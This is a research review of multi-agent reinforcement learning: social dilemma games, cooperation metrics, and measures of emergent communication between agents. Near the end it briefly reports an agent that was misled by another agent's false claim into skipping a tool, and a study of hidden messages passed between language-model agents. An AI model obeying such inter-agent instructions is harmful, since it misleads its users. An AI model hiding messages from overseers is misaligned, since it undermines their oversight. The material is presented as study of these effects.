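In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used the term "sequential social dilemma" for games in which cooperation and defection are whole policies instead of single actions. They built two such games on a grid. In both, two agents learn independently with deep Q-networks, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

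In *Gathering*, the agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits take the other agent out of the game for a set time. The shooter earns no points for this, but it has the apples to itself until its rival returns.

In *Wolfpack*, two agents are wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of it (the capture radius) earns a reward, which is larger if both wolves are that close.

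For Gathering, the researchers varied how quickly apples returned and how long a time-out lasted. They measured aggression by the beam-use rate, the number of shots divided by the time when both agents were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or time-outs were longer. For Wolfpack, the researchers varied the capture radius and the bonus for a joint catch, and measured cooperation by the average number of wolves per capture. This number rose with both the radius and the bonus.

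Some of the effect of the radius may come from how participating wolves are counted. If a wolf counts as taking part in a capture whenever it is within the radius, a larger radius will include more wolves even if neither wolf changes its path. Recounting the same recorded hunts with different radii would show how much of the effect comes from counting. The result for the bonus is more reliable, because changing the bonus doesn't change which wolves count.

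The average also combines different kinds of cooperation. Some pairs of wolves met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Both count as two wolves per capture.

### Turning policies into a payoff matrix

To find out whether these games had the incentives of a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues reduced each one to four payoffs:

- R, the reward when both players cooperate
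- P, the punishment when both defect
- T, the temptation, which a player earns by defecting against a cooperator
- S, the sucker's payoff, which a player earns by cooperating with a defector

A game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S

and if there is also greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The condition 2R > T + S means that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other. The prisoner's dilemma shown earlier has R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, so it has both greed and fear. Game theorists call a dilemma with only greed "Chicken" and one with only fear a "Stag Hunt".

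The researchers estimated the payoffs as follows:

1. Train many agents under different conditions.
2. Label some of the policies. In Gathering, "cooperators" came from training with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and "defectors" from training with scarce apples and long time-outs. In Wolfpack, cooperators came from training with a large radius and bonus, and defectors from training with a small radius and bonus.
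3. Choose a version of the game to analyse, such as one with a particular apple delay. Draw a cooperator and a defector for each player.
4. Play an episode of that version with each pairing, and enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
5. Repeat with new draws until the average in each cell settles, then check the inequalities.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix. Most versions of Gathering that met the conditions for a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts.

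These results depend heavily on how policies are labelled. The paper formally defines a policy as cooperative if its aggressiveness is below one threshold and as defecting if it is above another, and leaves policies between the thresholds out of the matrix. But the experiments labelled policies by where they had trained. Agents trained among scarce apples may have learned to reach apples faster as well as to shoot, in which case T would be high partly because defectors were better foragers. Researchers could test this by disabling the defectors' beam and measuring the matrix's payoffs again.

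The matrix also gives each player only two options. Mutual defection may be an equilibrium in the matrix but not in the full game, where a player could use another policy, such as firing only after a rival has fired. Training a new agent against a frozen defector would show whether such a policy earns more than defecting.

### Four measures of a shared harvest

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied twelve agents in a game now usually called Harvest. An apple is again worth 1 point, but its chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares:

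| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

Once agents have stripped a patch, nothing grows there until the next episode. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps with one hit. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably when it had a small map to itself, so the difficulty comes from sharing the map.

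The study introduced four measures of the group's behaviour, each averaged over episodes. Let N be the number of agents, L the number of steps in an episode and Rᵢ the return of agent i.

**Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step:

Efficiency = (R₁ + … + R_N) / L

**Equality** is based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

Equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

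Suppose two agents have returns of 10 and 30. The double sum counts their difference of 20 once in each direction, which makes 40. The denominator is 2 × 2 × 40 = 160, so equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. If one agent takes everything, equality is 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. Because this value depends on the number of agents, an equality of 0.75 means something different in a pair than in a large group.

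**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If tᵢ is the average time step of agent i's rewards, then

Sustainability = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N

Agents that harvest steadily for 1,000 steps score about 500, while agents that harvest steadily but strip the map by step 400 score about 200. The score depends on when agents harvest, not on whether they show restraint, so agents that waited and then took every apple in the last hundred steps would score about 950.

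**Peace** is the average number of agents in play:

Peace = (N × L − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / L

If the twelve agents suffer 120 full time-outs of 25 steps in an episode, they lose 3,000 steps and peace is (12,000 − 3,000) / 1,000 = 9. Shots that miss do not affect peace, but they would raise a beam-use rate.

### How peace fell while the harvest recovered

Perolat and colleagues describe three phases of training. They also plot equality, but they base their account of the phases on the other three measures.

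In the first phase, "naivety", efficiency was close to its peak. Agents moving at random collected apples slowly enough for them to grow back. Over about 900 episodes, the agents found no benefit in the beam and mostly stopped using it, so peace rose. They also got better at finding dense patches of apples, and sustainability began to fall.

The second phase, "tragedy", lasted until about episode 1,500. The agents had become such good harvesters that they stripped the map of apples around halfway through an episode. Sustainability dropped sharply, and at the lowest point the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

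In the third phase, "maturity", agents learned to remove a rival when apples were very scarce, and later did so even when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily. Efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their original levels.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to time-outs, which reduced the number of agents harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to grow back. When they repeated the training without the beam, final sustainability was considerably lower. This is good evidence that the recovery depended on the beam, but the beam could have helped either by thinning the population or by letting agents defend territory. Training without beams, using only as many agents as were usually in play in the third phase, would separate these effects. If this smaller group also harvested sustainably, thinning alone would be enough to explain the recovery.

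Experiments provide direct evidence that agents can learn to defend territory. When only one of the twelve agents could fire, it learned to keep the others out of a small area, where it harvested sustainably and earned more than they did. The others depleted most of the remaining map. Walls had a similar effect when all the agents could fire. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance took a large share of the apples, and equality was lower than on maps with several entrances or no walls. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but not if one was richer.

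*Gossip Agents*, an October 2026 study of reputation, also attributes sustainability in Harvest to the exclusion of rivals rather than to voluntary restraint. A high sustainability score is therefore not evidence that agents have learned to cooperate.

A two-by-two matrix cannot describe twelve players, so Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams, which plot the average return from each of two policies against the number of players using one of them. After 3,000 episodes, agents that fired the beam earned more than agents that didn't, however many others fired it. If these are the only two options, the Nash equilibrium is for all twelve to fire. But the group's average return was highest when five fired, so some conflict helped the group, though the equilibrium had more than was best for it.

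### What does frequent firing mean?

Beam use is easy to count, but calling it "aggression" is an interpretation. Agents could also fire often because they are exploring, because firing barely reduces their reward, or because they have learned to respond to scarcity.

Random actions set a minimum firing rate, as with serving in Pong. By the end of training in Gathering, 10% of actions were random, and the beam was one of eight available actions. An agent that never chose to fire would therefore still fire on about 1.25% of steps if exploration stayed on during measurement. At the start of training, when every action was random, it would fire on 12.5% of steps. Random actions best explain the early shots in Harvest, since the agents stopped firing as they learned.

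Scarcity complicates the comparison because it also reduces how much reward an agent loses by stopping to fire, from several points when it is surrounded by apples to almost nothing when it is waiting for the next one. Firing could therefore increase with scarcity even if hits were useless. Researchers could measure this effect by training agents at each level of scarcity with a beam that does nothing. If agents with a working beam fired more often than these agents, the difference would have to come from what a hit achieves.

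Researchers could distinguish a response to scarcity from a fixed habit by freezing policies trained where apples were scarce and testing them where apples are plentiful. An agent that responds to scarcity should fire less as soon as it sees more apples. Leibo and colleagues already tested the same policies at different levels of scarcity to fill in their payoff matrices, so this test would only have required them to count the shots.

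A response to scarcity can still be aggressive if the shots serve to remove a competitor. One test is to replace the rival with one that moves around but never takes an apple. If the agent keeps firing at it, the agent has probably learned to shoot at anything that looks like an opponent, whether or not it competes for apples.

Infrequent firing is also ambiguous, since an agent may rarely fire because it aims poorly rather than because it is peaceful. Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and that hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

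It also matters whom the agents hit. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten agents in Harvest, five of which earned 0.5 points per apple and five 1.5. In one condition, each agent lost reward if its earnings differed from the average of the others. Low and high earners hit rivals equally often, but high earners spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that low earners were targeting high earners to narrow the gap. High earners were hit more often, but these totals don't show by whom, and high earners could have been hitting each other. A table of shooters and targets would show which group was responsible.

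With another penalty for unequal earnings, the low earners stopped moving. The high earners then took the remaining apples and had a high sustainability score because half the population were inactive. Both problems disappeared when the penalty compared each agent's earnings with its own usual range.

### Why agents might avoid a harmless berry

Behaviour can also have a function that is not apparent from its direct payoff. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of twelve agents to collect berries, with eight agents in each episode. The berries came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each, but one colour was poisonous. An agent that ate a poisonous berry began to earn only 1 point per berry after 100 steps. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it could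 hardly learn which one had caused the harm.

Agents could punish each other with a beam that cost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. The study compared three conditions:

- *No rules.* Punishing always costs the shooter 20 points.
- *Important rule.* An agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour in the view of the others. Whoever punishes a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20.
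- *Silly rule.* The same rule applies, but eating one harmless kind of berry also marks an agent.

Without rules, agents did not learn to avoid the poison. With either set of rules they did, and the group eventually earned more even after subtracting the points lost to punishments. In the middle of training, groups in the third condition, which had an additional "silly" rule about a harmless berry, earned more than groups with only the important rule. This happened even though the silly rule prevented no damage and each successful punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points. The researchers trained 15 populations under each set of rules and divided training into ten periods. The advantage was statistically significant in the fourth and fifth periods, after correction for testing ten times.

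Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice at punishing. Agents had no reason to obey until others had learned to punish. A second forbidden berry gave them more offenders to practise on, and punishing is the same skill whichever berry was eaten. Consistent with this, populations that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 with the important rule. With the silly rule it was only −0.39, which could be chance with 15 populations.

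The researchers also tested frozen policies from 20 points in training. They put each agent in an empty room with either one berry or one marked agent and measured how soon it ate the berry or punished the marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry, so the difference was in what individual agents had learned. A further control could occasionally mark agents at random without forbidding a second berry. If that helped just as much, practice at punishing would be enough to explain the benefit.

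Avoiding the harmless berry is adaptive for these agents because eating it risks a 35-point punishment from others, though an observer might assume that their networks had confused it with the poisonous one. Among agents that never punish, the same habit would have no function. To test for such a function, researchers should therefore change the other agents as well as the berry. The experiment does not show that populations would invent silly rules themselves, since the experimenters supplied both the rules and the reward for enforcing them.

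### Melting Pot: testing agents with strangers

As the signalling agents in *Successful Misunderstandings* showed, success with familiar partners may not carry over to strangers. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a set of tests for this problem. A test scenario combines a familiar game, called the substrate, with a background population of agents that the tested agents have never met. All policies are frozen, and the score is the average return of the tested agents. (Researchers do something similar with pricing programs when they re-pair frozen agents from separate training runs.)

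Each scenario uses one of three modes. In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the strangers, which shows whether their way of working together still works when a few others join. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and the tested agents may have to follow the strangers' conventions. In universalisation mode, copies of one agent fill every role, which reveals whether that agent relies on others to do a different job.

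The first version had 21 games and more than 80 scenarios. One game, Clean Up, gives points for collecting fruit that grows only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no points, so each agent would do better to leave it to others. The background population for this game included agents that clean only if others are cleaning.

The study trained three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version where agents shared their rewards. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish versions, but scored closer to random play when tested with unfamiliar agents. The prosocial agents had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Each algorithm had a single training run per game, so small differences between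 algorithms could be due to chance, but the gap between training and test scores is less likely to be.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) continued to test agents with unfamiliar partners, and 23 teams later entered a contest based on its tests. *Beyond the high score* (2025) used the entries to profile each population's abilities, because a single total score can hide the difference between a population that cooperates well and one that is merely hard to exploit.

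### SocialJax: is the game really a dilemma?

Training in Melting Pot is slow. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine games of this kind to run on graphics processors, which made training at least 50 times faster on the same machine. It also gave each game its own measure of behaviour, such as the number of river tiles agents clean or the number of apples left on the map, and used Schelling diagrams to check that each game was a social dilemma.

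For the diagrams, the cooperators were agents trained on a shared reward, and the defectors were agents each trained on its own reward. The Clean Up diagram showed greed. Apples grew only if at least three cooperators cleaned the river, but once enough were cleaning, another agent got more reward by not helping. The diagram for the open version of Harvest showed fear. An agent did best by cooperating if everyone else did, but a single defector could ruin the harvest by taking the last apples in each patch, and then cooperating was no longer the better choice.

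Other studies have found different incentives in Harvest. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) tested a two-agent version and reported average payoffs per step of R ≈ 0.3, P ≈ 0.06, T ≈ 0.9 and S ≈ −0.01. The paper describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs show both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). But 2R is about 0.6 and T + S is about 0.89, so the game fails the condition that mutual cooperation should pay more than taking turns exploiting each other. The pair earned more in total when one agent kept stunning the other than when both held back, which fits Perolat's finding that exclusion can help the harvest.

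| Study | "Cooperators" | "Defectors" | Incentives found in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Do not use the beam | Use the beam | Using the beam always pays more |
| Guo and colleagues | Trained on shared reward | Trained on own reward | Fear |
| *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* | Do not stun, and sometimes wait for regrowth | Stun rivals and strip the apples | Greed and fear, but taking turns beats mutual cooperation |

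The studies also used different maps and numbers of agents, so the labels may not explain all the disagreement. Still, an agent that restrains its harvest but shoots intruders would be a defector in Perolat's analysis and might well be a cooperator in Guo's. Separating the two behaviours would give four kinds of policy (with or without restraint, and with or without the beam) and show which behaviour creates the dilemma.

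The behaviour measures in SocialJax need the same care, because counting the apples left on the map measures restraint only if researchers also check the harvest. In open Harvest, selfish agents left about 1 apple and had a return of 67, while agents trained on a shared reward left about 24 and had a return of 420. Agents trained to be fully altruistic left about 38, but their return was only about 255. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may leave apples for others to pick, and in the extreme case, a group that harvested nothing would score very well on apples left.

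Guo and colleagues also varied how much of their reward agents shared. In Clean Up, the average return was about 0 with no sharing, 970 with full sharing and 1,780 when a point for another agent was worth half as much as a point of one's own. Returns at this last setting varied widely (a standard deviation of 340), but the result makes sense because, with full sharing, an agent can benefit from cleaning that it didn't do, and it is hard to learn which actions earned the reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies a related measure of self-interest to Harvest, Clean Up and a game about mushrooms.

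Researchers still use Perolat's four measures. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), for example, applies them to programs that language models write to play Clean Up. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests frontier AI models in more open-ended dilemmas, adds a measure of how evenly agents share the cleaning. If sᵢ is agent i's share of the work, the effective number of cleaners is 1 / Σ sᵢ². With five agents, this is 5 if they all clean equally and 1 if one does everything. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 1 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5. A high number doesn't prove success, because five agents that each clean a single tile also score 5. No model in *OpenSocialJax* fully resolved either of its two dilemmas.

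## Messages that predict actions but influence no one

Agents in Harvest and Clean Up affect each other only through what they do on the map. Researchers can also give agents a channel for sending symbols, which have no meaning at the start of training, and study whether a code develops. In a working code, messages usually match something the sender sees or is about to do, so researchers often look for this match. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found that the match can appear even when the messages have almost no effect on the agents that receive them.

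### Signalling and listening

In the experiments, two agents saw a pair of payoff matrices, one for each player. One agent, picked at random, sent a single symbol, and the other replied with one. Both then acted at the same time and collected their rewards. The messages didn't change the payoffs, an arrangement game theorists call "cheap talk". The smallest game had two actions per player and four possible messages. The larger ones had four actions with six messages and eight actions with ten messages. The players' interests partly overlapped, so each had some reason to coordinate.

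Lowe and colleagues distinguish two requirements for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that messages change what the receiver does. A driver who indicates before every turn is signalling, but the driver behind is listening only if the indicator changes how they drive.

Most of the measures that researchers were using at the time captured signalling. One of them, *speaker consistency*, is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

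SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of games in which the agent sends m and then does a. Suppose an agent takes two actions equally often and always sends one symbol before the first action and another before the second. Each of these two combinations has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if messages and actions were unrelated. The ratio is 2 for both, so SC = ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the symbol matches the action only 80% of the time, SC falls to about 0.19. If messages and actions are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and SC is zero.

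The receiver appears nowhere in this formula. An agent talking to an empty room could have a perfect score.

### Changing the message

*Instantaneous coordination*, an existing measure, quantifies influence as the mutual information between one agent's message and the *other* agent's action, but it can miss listening that depends on the situation. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always makes the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to "I will take action 1" is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half. When many games are pooled, the message and the reply look unrelated, although the receiver uses the message every time.

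Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed the *causal influence of communication* (CIC), which intervenes on the message within a single game. Barton and colleagues had to replace a predator's whole movement to see whether its partners reacted, but a researcher can swap a symbol and leave everything else as it was. The calculation works like this:

1. Generate a game and hold the payoffs fixed.
2. Give the receiver each possible message in turn, and record the probability p(a | m) of each of its actions.
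3. Weight these probabilities by how likely the sender was to send each message, p(m), and add them up to get the receiver's overall action probabilities, p(a).
4. Calculate the mutual information for this game, Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | m) ln [ p(a | m) / p(a) ].
5. Repeat for many games and take the average.

If the receiver would act the same way whatever the message, p(a | m) equals p(a) and the result is zero.

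If a sender always uses the same symbol in a given game, as a very reliable sender might, its messages don't vary. The weighting in step 3 then makes the formula give zero, even if the receiver would obey any other symbol. Giving every message equal weight would avoid this problem. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, describes a related measure called "message effect", which compares the receiver's response to the actual message with its average response to alternatives. The response includes both the receiver's next action and its next message.

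### A convincing case for communication

Lowe and colleagues first trained agents on payoffs that never changed, and no signalling developed. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs shown earlier, agents earned an average of 1.001, the payoff for mutual defection. Speaker consistency was zero there and at most 0.015 in the other fixed games. An agent that plays the same game every time can adapt directly to its opponent's actions, so messages add little.

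They then drew new payoffs at random for every round. Speaker consistency rose to 0.187 in the smallest game and to 0.476 and 0.541 in the larger ones. Agents that sent random symbols, used as a baseline, scored 0.016 or lower. In a plot of two trained policies, one agent clearly indicated its next action.

When the payoffs keep changing, it is harder to predict what the other player will do, so a message about its intentions would help both sides where their interests overlap. Someone who had measured only signalling could therefore reasonably have concluded that the agents had learned to tell each other their plans.

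The CIC results contradicted this:

| Payoff matrix | Possible messages | Lowest CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

The lowest values are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of possible messages, and Lowe and colleagues state that these values correspond to no effect. A reader who expects "no influence" to be zero would therefore mistake 1.4 or 2.3 for a strong effect. The formula they print would give zero when there is no effect, so the published values seem to include a constant. Only the excess over the lowest value matters, and on average it was 0.022, 0.005 and less than 0.001.

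The claim that messages had no effect in the vast majority of games is based on the last column. The 2% margin is wider than it sounds, because it is a percentage of the floor, not the effect. In the smallest game it allows an excess of 0.028. If a sender used two symbols equally often, and the receiver took the first action 61% of the time after one symbol and 39% after the other, the excess would be about 0.024 and the game would count as showing no effect. "Little effect" is a safer description, and in about a tenth of the smallest games the influence exceeded even this margin.

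### Signalling to nobody

Stronger evidence comes from training agents whose messages could not influence anyone. Each agent sent a symbol as before, but its partner received one drawn at random. The researchers calculated speaker consistency from the symbols the agents had sent, not from the random replacements. They also trained agents with the learning signal for messages switched off, and agents that used separate networks for messages and actions:

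| Training condition | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of messages | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no detectable difference to signalling or reward. In the smallest game, reward was 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with ordinary ones, and the results were similarly close in the other games. The agents signalled just as much when signalling could not help them, so they can't have learned to do it because it helped.

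The cause was the network's design. Each agent had one network with two shared layers, followed by one output for actions and another for messages. To produce good actions, the network needs internal features that make games calling for different actions easy to tell apart. Lowe and colleagues plotted the last shared layer's activity for 100 games and found that the games were separated by the action the agent would take.

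The message output takes the same features as input. Suppose they reduce to one number, h, which is positive when the agent will take action 1 and negative when it will take action 2. If the message output still has its random starting weights, it might give symbol A a score of 0.3h and symbol B a score of −0.5h. A then has the higher score whenever h is positive, and B whenever h is negative, so the symbol predicts the action perfectly even though the message output has not been trained. This is why most of the signalling remained when message training was switched off.

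When separate networks produced the actions and messages, the message output could no longer use features sorted by action, and speaker consistency in the smallest game fell from 0.202 to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues write that it "completely disappears", which is too strong for the middle game, where it was still 0.124, compared with 0.008 for random symbols. Some of the remaining consistency may be unavoidable, because both networks receive the same payoffs and their outputs will be related if each responds to those payoffs in any regular way.

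### Why the messages were no use

Accidental signals could still have been useful, because an agent should benefit from attending to a symbol that predicts its partner's next move.

To find out why this didn't happen, Lowe and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict the opponent's action from what an agent observes or from the activity in its last hidden layer. Leaving out the opponent's message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy. The messages were redundant because both players could see both payoff matrices and work out from them what the other was likely to do.

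The sender had no private observations to report, so the result depends on the task as well as the network. In *referential games*, a common alternative, only the sender knows which object is the target, and the receiver has to pick it out. Choosing an object is the receiver's only action, so Lowe and colleagues consider success in such games an adequate measure of communication.

*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) has more direct evidence that private information matters. It varied how much the agents' observations overlapped and compared agents with and without messages. Messages made little difference in most conditions, but consistently helped when the agents observed entirely different things.

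### How far the finding extends

Lowe and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm, and found the same pattern. In the smallest game, speaker consistency was 0.169 with ordinary messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks.

They conjecture that accidental signalling could occur wherever actions and messages share layers, a common design in reinforcement learning, but they don't claim that it occurs often. Their version of CIC measures only the effect of one symbol on the receiver's next action, so it can miss messages that consist of several symbols or that matter only many steps later. Testing every possible phrase would take too long, so they suggest sampling a few from the sender's policy and following the receiver for longer. Speaker consistency has a similar limitation, because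 a message about something the agent saw earlier may have no connection with its next action.

The type of signalling measure they criticise is still in use. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three predators search a 10 × 10 grid for prey. The messages predators sent when they first saw the prey were significantly more alike than messages from episodes without a sighting. This is good evidence of signalling, and the paper rightly treats listening as a separate matter. But seeing the prey presumably changes a predator's internal features greatly, so untrained messages might show the same pattern. Repeating the comparison on agents trained with scrambled messages would show how much of the similarity depends on other agents receiving the messages intact.

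### Why deleting messages is a poor test

Lowe and colleagues point out that switching off the communication channel could reduce a team's performance even if the messages contained no useful information, so a drop does not prove that the agents were listening. Suppose a trained team wins 90% of its games, but only 60% after a researcher sets every message to zero. The networks may never have received a blank message in training, and neural networks often behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

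Lowe et al. (2019) formally define positive listening by comparing an agent's response to a message with its response to a vector of zeros. An agent that stops whenever any message arrives would satisfy this definition, even though it has not learned to tell messages apart. Causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids this weakness by comparing messages that agents actually use. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, added a stricter definition, in which the receiver's response to one message must differ from its response to several others.

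For comparing rewards, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without it, both from scratch. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, raise a further difficulty: a channel also makes the network larger, and the extra capacity might help agents learn even if they never communicate. A third set trained with scrambled messages would control for this, because its networks would be the same size. (Random symbols also add noise to the agents' input, so this comparison could slightly exaggerate the value of real messages.)

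Scrambling the symbols can also miss communication that doesn't depend on them. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of the symbols they sent. Changing one symbol at a time can miss the influence of a redundant message. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), agents that trained on a noisy channel built redundancy into their messages, and the receiver could choose correctly from only part of one. A researcher who altered a single symbol might see no change and wrongly conclude that the receiver was ignoring the message.

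*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) changes a frozen agent's state to see whether its message changes, replaces incoming messages with a "silence" symbol, and tests mismatched pairs of agents. If agents use the silence symbol in training, it should disrupt them less than a blank message would. Mismatched pairs are useful because the receiver still gets real messages, but from a sender whose code it may not share.

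### Influence is not the same as usefulness

If agents ignore each other's messages, one option is to reward them for influencing each other. Lazaridou and Baroni report that this improved coordination in 2019 work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. But *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) gave agents a bonus when their messages changed the recipient's estimate of future reward, and found that a large bonus destabilised learning of the main task, while a small one had no effect.

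Influence can also do harm. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example with AI agents that use software tools. When asked for the current temperature, the receiver correctly picked the weather tool on its own. A second agent then told it that the tool had already run and that it should read the stored messages instead, and the receiver wrongly did so. CIC would count this as successful listening because it measures how much behaviour changes, not whether the change is an improvement.

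*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) adapts these measures to pairs of language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. The test replaces the sender's message with one the sender produced for a different problem. The replacement has the right form and about the right length, so it is much less disruptive than a blank. Any difference in accuracy between using the original message and using the replacement must come from content specific to the problem. An irrelevant message would also produce the rest of the channel's effect, measured against sending no message.

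They tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH-500). The effects are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model and problems | Total effect of messages | Effect of an irrelevant message | Added by relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Larger model, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
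| Smaller model, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Larger model, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the model used the messages even though adding them hardly changed its accuracy. Receiving any message made the model worse, but relevant content recovered most of the loss. In the last row, the model gained ten points with messages, but it gained about eight from messages about other problems, so little of the gain came from relevant content.

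The samples are small (40 to 100 problems per condition), so the two content effects for the larger model could be chance. The models also didn't learn their messages by reinforcement learning, so the results are only weak evidence about emergent codes. But the method would be easy to apply to emergent codes too: Lowe's agents could have received messages from other rounds of the game, which would keep the usual mix of symbols and remove only their connection with the current payoffs.

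Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself, using the same amount of computation. For the smaller model on GSM8K, this worked about as well as the sender's message. Relevant content helped, but there is no clear evidence that it had to come from a second agent.

### What do the messages mean?

We can know that a receiver uses a message without knowing what the message means. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a referential game in which agents learned to communicate about photographs of some 500 kinds of object. The agents did nearly as well when researchers tested them on blobs of random noise. The game only required them to compare shallow visual properties of two pictures, and they had probably learned to do that rather than invent words for dogs and cars.

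Labelling symbols is difficult even when they refer to recognisable features. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) recorded the symbols that agents used in 100,000 interactions about photographs of faces. Symbols tended to accompany groups of features that often occur together, such as being male, grey-haired and not young. Someone who checked only hair colour could have found plenty of evidence that such a symbol meant "grey hair".

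Several newer methods search for meanings automatically. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, group messages by a property of the image and look for positions where the symbol is always the same. In one experiment with images of two shapes in a particular spatial arrangement, seven of the ten message positions never varied. The others carried some information about the shapes, but the method found none about their arrangement. The agents' vision system had averaged its features over the whole image, which tends to lose spatial detail, so the gap may come from what the senders could see rather than what they learned to communicate.

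The same kind of agents identified the target about 95% of the time with photographs of people, animals and round objects, but their *topographic similarity*, a measure of whether similar images get similar messages, was close to zero. At least one sender seemed to use whole messages for single concepts, rather than building descriptions from reusable parts as human languages do.

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, look for the smallest meaningful units in agents' messages. Their algorithm finds the symbol sequence and meaning with the highest mutual information, removes that pair from the records and repeats. In one game, the sequence "3, 6" went with "not grey". Units were often longer than one symbol, so treating each symbol as a word would be a mistake. It was more common for several units to share a meaning than for one unit to have several, which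 makes sense because ambiguity reduces the agents' reward and having spare words does not.

Nobody has a correct dictionary of an emergent language to check these results against, so Boldt and Mortensen validated their algorithm on artificial languages and human text. The algorithm also works only from messages and their contexts, so its dictionary describes signalling in detail. To find out whether a receiver reads "3, 6" as "not grey", a researcher would have to insert it into other messages and see whether the receiver starts avoiding grey objects.

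*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses an intervention of this kind. One agent knows which of ten codes to look up, and the other has the table of codes. The researchers change an entry in the table without changing anything the first agent sees, then check whether the first agent's final answer changes to match. This test is more specific than CIC because it predicts the new answer, not just that the answer will change.

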